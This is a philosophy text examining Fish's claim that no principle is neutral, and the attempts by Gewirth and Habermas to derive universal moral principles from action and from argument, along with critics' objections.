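Often a policy's aim or its justification is neutral, but not both. If a king supports one church only because he thinks a single church will prevent civil war, his aim is not neutral, but his justification may be. John Locke's case for toleration was partly the reverse. He wanted the state to leave most churches alone, and one of his reasons was the Christian belief that God does not accept insincere worship.

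The reading textbooks in Hawkins County were plainly not neutral in effect. Whether their aim was neutral depends on whether the schools wanted only to teach reading and civil peace, or also wanted children to be less certain of their religion. Many faiths can accept the justification that people of different faiths have to share a country. Fish's best examples are about effects, and they do not show that neutrality of aim or justification is impossible.

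People who disagree about principles can still agree to use a lottery, because they can support it for different reasons. If the council draws lots for a Saturday that two groups want, it does not aim to help either of them. Some people will think the lottery stops favouritism, and others may believe that God guides the result, as the apostles did when they cast lots to replace Judas. But a lottery assumes that the entrants have equally good claims. Ronald Dworkin, whose example Waldron discusses, imagined a parent with one dose of medicine and two sick children, one of them dying and the other merely uncomfortable. Tossing a coin would give the children equal chances, but it would hardly show equal concern for them. Someone who believes that a racist group should never march will likewise not think it fair to give that group an even chance.

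Equal speaking time has the same difficulty. Suppose ten residents want to speak in favour of a march and two against it, and the council has 36 minutes. If each speaker gets three minutes, the supporters have 30 minutes and the opponents six. If each side gets 18 minutes, every opponent can talk for nine minutes and every supporter for less than two. Both arrangements are equal, so the council has to decide whether it owes equal time to each speaker or to each side. Still, residents who disagree about the march might well agree on the answer, particularly if they choose it before they know how many speakers each side will have.

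### Begging the question against whom?

Whether a premise begs the question depends on the person it is addressed to. It begs the question against someone who could accept it only by already accepting the conclusion. Suppose a teacher tells Vicki Frost that children should read about many religions because they ought to choose their own. This begs the question against her, since she disputes that her children should choose. The same argument would not beg the question against a father who agrees that his son should choose but had assumed the boy would learn enough about other religions at home.

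The teacher could also tell Frost that small churches are safe only where their neighbours have learned to tolerate them. Frost can accept this without first accepting the reading books. She may answer that her children's souls matter more than her church's safety, or that children can learn tolerance from other stories. The argument would then have failed to persuade her, but it would not have assumed its conclusion. The parents in *Mozert* relied on the constitutional right to free exercise of religion, so they and the school board shared at least that principle, even if their reasons for valuing it differed.

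Likewise, equal concern may beg the question against Rashdall, who thought some races count for more, but not against a minister who says he cares about the safety of everyone he governs and then hands out gas masks only to citizens. A principle can therefore rest on a contested value and still be a fair premise among people who share that value.

This also affects how much the third premise needs to establish. There are two ways to read it:

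- For every standard, there is some possible person who rejects it.
- For every dispute, and every standard that would settle it, one of the parties to that dispute rejects the standard.

Fish makes a good case for the first, since any principle with content rules something out and somebody could always want what it rules out. But the dilemma needs the second. The second would be true only if nobody ever accepted a principle before discovering that it told against them, and people do this fairly often, as Bennett's cases of embarrassment illustrate. The first premise has a similar fault, because people in real disputes usually agree on a good deal more than treating like cases alike. (Alan Gewirth and Jürgen Habermas hoped to answer even the first reading, by finding premises that nobody who acts or argues could reject.)

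### Does Fish exempt himself?

Fish says that no principle is neutral, which sounds like a universal claim that he expects readers of every political persuasion to accept. Critics ask whether this claim, too, serves his own side. He answers that he is describing what principles are like, not proposing another one for settling disputes. Someone can say that all maps leave things out without that remark being a map. This seems enough to clear Fish of contradicting himself, much as Harman avoids contradiction because his relativism about morality is not itself a moral judgement.

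Fish goes further and says that nothing practical follows from his thesis. A judge who accepts it will still have her convictions about free speech and will still have to decide the case. He does not ask people to give up the language of neutral principles, since it may help them win. In later essays he allowed that some values may be right for everyone, but denied that anyone can prove which ones to the satisfaction of all sides.

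That position is much milder than the title of his book suggests, and a defender of universal principles could accept most of it. She can believe that cruelty is wrong whoever commits it and admit that she cannot prove this to a coherent Caligula. If nothing follows from Fish's thesis, it gives no one a reason to distrust people who appeal to principle. If it does give such a reason, he needs to say whether the distrust should extend to his own allies when they invoke equality or free speech. He would probably reply that he distrusts his opponents because he thinks their goals are bad. But that is an objection to their goals, and he would have it even if their principles were perfectly neutral.

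## Attempts to derive universal principles from action and from argument

Fish's case against neutral principles would fail if there were a principle with real content that nobody could reject without self-contradiction. Alan Gewirth and Jürgen Habermas both looked for one. Each started from something every opponent already does, which for Gewirth is acting and for Habermas is arguing, and tried to show that anyone who does it has already accepted a moral principle, knowingly or not. They hoped to show that people who reject their principles refute themselves, much as a man does when he shouts "I am not making a sound."

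A principle derived from premises that its opponents already rely on would not beg the question against anybody. But the starting point has to be something that people cannot easily give up. Hare started from the meaning of "ought", and a creditor can escape his argument by not using the word, but it is much harder to stop acting.

### Gewirth's argument from action

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth counts behaviour as action only if it is voluntary and has a purpose. He then reasons in the first person, roughly as follows:

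1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act successfully for any purpose at all, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
4. So I must hold that other people ought not to take them from me, which is to claim a right to them.
5. My reason for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes to fulfil.
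6. So I must accept that every agent has the same right.

In step 2, "good" has no moral meaning. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains, a burglar regards his burglary as good in this sense, since otherwise he would not commit it. Freedom means controlling one's actions by one's own unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health and food, protection from harms such as theft and broken promises, and the means to achieve more, such as education and income.

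The conclusion is the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to respect "the generic rights of your recipients as well as of yourself". Recipients are the people whom an action affects, and generic rights are rights to freedom and well-being. The principle is substantive, since it forbids slavery and theft and requires people to help others when they can do so without comparable loss to themselves. White, in *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, imagines a diner trained in first aid who has promised his wife a romantic evening. When a stranger at the next table starts to choke, the diner has to help because the stranger's life matters more than the promise, a conclusion that does not follow from "Treat like cases alike".

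Gewirth argued that each agent must *accept* that all agents have rights, because otherwise the agent contradicts something they accept just by being an agent. He called a judgement of this kind dialectically necessary. He did not try to derive rights directly from facts about what people need.

### From needing something to claiming a right to it

Most of the argument's problems begin at step 4. In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre granted that every rational agent needs some freedom and well-being, but denied that this commits anyone to claiming a right to them. If I have a right to something, others ought not to interfere, but no duty on their part follows from my needing it alone. He added that rights presuppose established social rules, so claiming a right in a society without them would be like presenting a cheque in a society without money.

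White replies that MacIntyre overlooked the difference between goods we happen to want and goods we cannot do without. This is unfair, because MacIntyre explicitly extended his point to goods that everybody needs. MacIntyre's comparison with cheques is less convincing. Gewirth pointed out that slaves have claimed a right to freedom even when their masters recognised no such right, and the masters presumably understood the claim.

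Gewirth also had an argument for the step. Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, sets it out as a proof by contradiction:

- Suppose I deny that I have a right to freedom and well-being.
- Then I deny that other people ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone.
- So I accept that other people may take them away.
- So I accept that I may be left without them.
- But I have already accepted that I *must* have them.

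"I must have freedom" and "Other people may take it" contradict each other only if "must" and "may" concern the same thing. The first seems to state what I need for my purposes, whereas the second concerns what other people are allowed to do. In an ancient puzzle, two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that will keep only one of them afloat. Each must have the plank to survive and will fight for it, yet each can think the other does nothing forbidden by fighting back.

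Gewirth answered that both words are prudential, meaning that they express what the agent needs for his own purposes. On this reading there is a real contradiction, because a sailor who needs the plank cannot also say that losing it would be compatible with his needs. But the right he then has to claim is very weak. Claiming it amounts to saying that the other sailor's success would be fatal to him, and the other sailor can agree and keep pushing.

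Bernard Williams raised a similar objection in 1985, arguing that a rational agent does not have to want a rule that protects his freedom. He would choose such a rule if the only alternative were one that entitled others to remove his freedom, but he can also want no rule at all. He can regard interference as neither permitted nor forbidden and still hope that nobody interferes. Williams also asked why, if wanting freedom entitles an agent to claim a right to it, wanting to succeed in all his projects does not entitle him to claim a right to that too.

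Gewirth's most persistent defender is the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld (1991), whose book classifies and answers the criticisms. In *Williams’ False Dilemma*, Beyleveld (2013) replies that the argument starts from a principle rather than from wanting: anyone who pursues an end ought to take the necessary means or give up the end. An agent can always give up a particular project, but freedom and well-being are means to every project, so he ought to defend them for as long as he wants to act. This answers the question about projects well.

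Beyleveld's reply to the other objection is less successful. He argues that an agent has to oppose any interference with his freedom and well-being that is against his will. If the agent regarded such interference as neither permitted nor forbidden, he would be leaving himself free not to oppose it. Beyleveld concludes that the agent must regard it as forbidden. But the sailor on the plank opposes the other man because he will drown otherwise, which is reason enough even if he does not believe that the other man is breaking a rule.

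*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* argues instead that prudence would require someone to claim rights if we consider that person only as an agent. That may be true, but Williams's objection was that "there is no way of being a rational agent and no more", and it is hard to see why a particular sailor should reason as if there were.

### From my claim to yours

Suppose that step 4 succeeds and each of us must claim a right to freedom and well-being. A clever man might say that he has this right because he is clever, and that stupid people do not have it. Gewirth has a neat reply. The clever man must then accept that he would lose the right if he lost his cleverness. But he would still be an agent, and every agent has to claim the right, so he would have to claim it and deny it at once. This is a strong argument against people like Rashdall, who thought that some races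 counted for more, provided that step 4 holds. (It does not rule out claiming some *extra* right on account of cleverness.)

Williams accepted that if being an agent is enough to give me a right, it is enough to give everybody the same right. He denied that the earlier steps had established a right of that kind. Let A(x, y) mean that x must accept that nobody may interfere with y's freedom and well-being against y's will. There are then two conclusions that Gewirth might have reached:

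- ∀x A(x, x). Each agent must stand up for himself or herself.
- ∀x ∀y A(x, y). Each agent must respect everyone.

The Principle of Generic Consistency requires each agent to respect other agents' freedom as well as their own. Williams thought that an argument from what each agent needs could support only something like the claim that each agent has a reason to protect their own freedom.

Beyleveld says in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?* that this objection would be sound if Gewirth had argued from an agent's needs alone. On Beyleveld's reading, Albert must claim the right because he could not otherwise understand what it is to be an agent. And Albert cannot think of himself as the particular agent he is without thinking of himself as *an* agent, which Brenda is too. So they have the same reason for their claims, not just parallel reasons, and each has to respect what the other must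 claim.

But having the same reason is not enough. Anna and Ben, the parents in the earlier example, have the same reason to look after their own children, but neither has to look after the other's. Beyleveld can answer that Albert's claim is different because it is about what *Brenda* must not do. If she must leave him alone because he is an agent, he must leave her alone too.

That is right, but the argument then depends on what "must" means. If Albert means only that Brenda's interference would defeat his purposes, he can admit that his interference would defeat hers and still interfere. If he means that Brenda has a reason not to interfere, whatever her own purposes are, then step 6 follows, but the first three steps don't support that claim. This seems to be the most serious problem for Gewirth's argument, because each reading of "must" supports one of the contested steps but leaves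 the other unsupported.

Andrew Chitty made a related objection in 2008, that if Agnes's claims depend on her own willingness to act, universalising them protects Brian only as far as Agnes's purposes require. Beyleveld and Bos (2009), in *The Foundational Role of the Principal of Instrumental Reason in Gewirth’s Argument*, reply that Agnes has to make the claim because she has to reason from ends to means, and that this requirement comes before any question of her interests. But this requirement concerns how Agnes pursues her own ends, and it is not clear how it could oblige her to protect Brian's.

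A sceptic can also ask, as David Enoch did in 2006, why Agnes should care whether she counts as an agent. Beyleveld answers that she cannot coherently ask what to care about while implying that she is not an agent. This answer is reasonable if agents have the commitments he describes, but most of Gewirth's critics deny that they do.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, formalised the argument in Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs, and found it valid after fixing some minor problems. They treated an agent's necessary claims rather like the sentence "I am here now", which is true whenever anyone says it, although it states a different fact each time. This explains quite well how a first-person claim can be unavoidable. It also illustrates Williams's worry, because I can accept that you speak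 truly when you say "I am here now" without being where you are. The program can confirm only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Someone who thinks that needs do not support claims of right will reject whichever premise connects the two.

White reports that Gewirth's work has received little attention since about 2000, but it still has defenders. Beyleveld and Brownsword (2025), in *The future possibility of bioethics, biolaw and the rule of law*, present the Principle of Generic Consistency as the categorical imperative, Kant's term for a command that binds every rational being. They add that, given human nature, people can approach its ideal only in small steps.

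### Habermas's argument from argument

Habermas, a German philosopher and social theorist, began in the 1980s from what people take for granted when they argue seriously. To argue with someone is to try to convince her by reasons, and he thought that anyone who does this has accepted certain rules:

- Everyone who can speak and act may take part.
- Everyone may question any claim, make new claims, and express their own attitudes, wishes and needs.
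- Nobody may use force or threats to prevent this.

People who break these rules undermine their own claims about the result. For example, a committee cannot sensibly announce, "By silencing the members who disagreed, we convinced ourselves that the policy is justified." Habermas calls this a performative contradiction, a conflict between what people say and what they must assume in saying it.

He held that these rules, together with an account of what it means to justify a norm, imply a principle of universalisation that he labelled (U):

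- A norm is valid only if everyone affected can freely accept the effects, including side effects, that its general observance would probably have on each person's interests, and prefers them to the effects of the known alternatives.

This combines a universal practice test with role reversal. But a person can carry out Kant's procedure alone, whereas Habermas wanted the people affected to take part in a real discussion.

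The rules of argument concern who may speak, while (U) concerns which norms are valid. Vicki Frost, who objected to the Tennessee reading books, could listen to everyone at a school meeting and answer them politely, yet still believe that the Bible, and not the interests of everyone present, settles what her children should read. She would have followed every rule of argument and rejected (U). The German philosopher Albrecht Wellmer argued more generally that rules of reasoning require us to consider arguments regardless of who makes them, whereas we owe moral duties to people whatever they argue.

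The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a former student of Habermas, reached a very different conclusion from the same starting point. In 1988 he argued that nobody can argue without exclusive control of his own body and of the resources that keep him alive. He concluded that anyone who argues has already accepted strong rights of private property, which would rule out much of the welfare state. But needing to control something during a conversation does not imply a right to own it permanently, since a slave can argue with his master although the law lets him own nothing. Hoppe's argument also raises a problem for Habermas, because if two people can derive such different politics from the rules of argument, those rules probably do not determine which politics is right.

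Habermas claimed that (U) follows from his premises but never set out the derivation in full. William Rehg tried to supply it in 1991. He thought he could reach (U) without begging the question if he spelled out the premises suitably and added a fairly harmless assumption about the circumstances in which people discuss norms. But the derivation needs an assumption that explains why people's interests decide whether a norm is valid. People who have already agreed to settle their conflict by considering everyone's interests will find that assumption harmless, but Frost will not.

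Finlayson argues in *Modernity and morality in Habermas's discourse ethics* that neither Habermas nor his followers ever produced a formal derivation, and that the one Habermas proposed is impossible. By 1996 Habermas himself was describing (U) as a proposal he had reached by abduction, meaning a hypothesis put forward because it would explain the evidence. That is much weaker than showing that opponents of (U) contradict themselves. Heath (2014) argues in *Rebooting Discourse Ethics* that Habermas's later revisions also undercut the original argument, because they separate the discussion of norms from the analysis of speech on which the argument relied.

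Some critics would drop (U) altogether. Heath objected in an earlier book that it ties moral validity to interests without justification, and *In Defence of the Universalization Principle in Discourse Ethics* (Abizadeh 2005) defends it against him. The principle may well be worth defending, but if it does not follow from the rules of argument, it is one moral view among others and needs the same kind of support as they do.

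### The man who claims no rights

Suppose a man takes his neighbour's boat because he wants to go fishing. He claims no right to it, because he thinks nobody has a right to anything. If she takes it back, he will fight her for it but will not complain that she has wronged him. He is sincere and, unlike the coherent Caligula, he wants ordinary things.

Martin Golding put a case like this to Gewirth. He argued that such a man neither asserts nor denies that he has rights, because the word is not part of his vocabulary. Gewirth conceded that the objection would be conclusive if a prudent person could do without "ought" and "right" altogether, and tried to show that nobody can. Suppose the boat sinks, and the man can save himself only by swimming ashore:

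- He must accept "I ought to swim ashore."
- So he must accept "I ought to be free to swim ashore."
- So he must accept "Other people ought not to stop me."
- He must regard their holding back as something they owe him, so he must accept that he has a right to it.

The first line is convincing, since he would hardly be prudent if he denied it. But "I ought to be free to swim ashore" need only mean that he will drown if he isn't. He can add that other people will stop him if it suits them, and that they will be making no mistake. White's version has the same gap. White says that if it is all right for you to resist a kidnapper, the kidnapper cannot have a right to seize you. This is true if having a right means that the other person has a duty to give way. But the man with the boat does not think that kidnappers have such a right. He thinks that they may try to seize him and that he may resist.

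Gewirth's argument does better against most actual thieves, but its first three steps are not needed against them. A burglar who finds his own house emptied will probably be indignant. If he protests that nobody should take what a person needs to live, his victims can say the same to him. By protesting, he has made a claim on other people, so the ordinary demand to treat like cases alike is enough to show that he is inconsistent.

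Habermas's argument is even weaker against the man with the boat, who takes it without arguing. If he stops to explain himself to his neighbour, he may have to let her answer, but he can still row away afterwards. Habermas replied that nobody can refuse to argue for long. We grow up in relationships where people reach an understanding by giving reasons, and he thought that someone who withdrew from all of them would eventually destroy himself. That may be true of complete withdrawal, but this man can talk with his friends about politics and his children's schooling and refuse to discuss only the boat. Even if refusing did threaten his sanity, that would give him a practical reason to talk to people without proving that he had contradicted himself.

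The man could also create a problem for Habermas by joining the argument. Suppose he says he does not accept the effects of a norm against taking boats because he does better without one. If his refusal counts, the norm is invalid under (U). If it does not count because he is being unreasonable, Habermas needs a standard of reasonableness, as Rawls did. Habermas could say that the man must give his neighbour's interests the same weight as his own, but a person can follow all the rules of argument without having this impartial concern, which Hare also had to bring in.

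### If the contested steps fail

Even if step 4 fails, Gewirth has shown that we need freedom and well-being whatever else we want. People with very different ideas of a good life can accept this, though they may disagree about details such as what counts as education. Beyleveld argues that anyone who already thinks that all agents deserve equal concern and respect must then accept the Principle of Generic Consistency, even if the step from my claim to yours is a mistake. *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (Beyleveld, 2012) acknowledges that Gewirth's larger claim has met "widespread scepticism" and applies this more modest argument to human rights. If all human beings are equal in dignity and rights, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights states, they must have equal rights to what they need to act at all.

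A government that accepts the Declaration could not object that this argument begs the question. But the argument would not persuade Rashdall or the man with the boat, because neither accepts the premise about equality.

If the derivation of (U) fails, Habermas can still hold anyone who claims other people's reasoned agreement to the rules of argument. Suppose the council says that the residents discussed its rules on marches and agreed to them. Members of the disliked group can object that the council kept them out of the meeting. The council cannot reply that their views were irrelevant, because it claimed the agreement of the residents, who include them. But it can stop claiming that anyone agreed and go on enforcing the rules.
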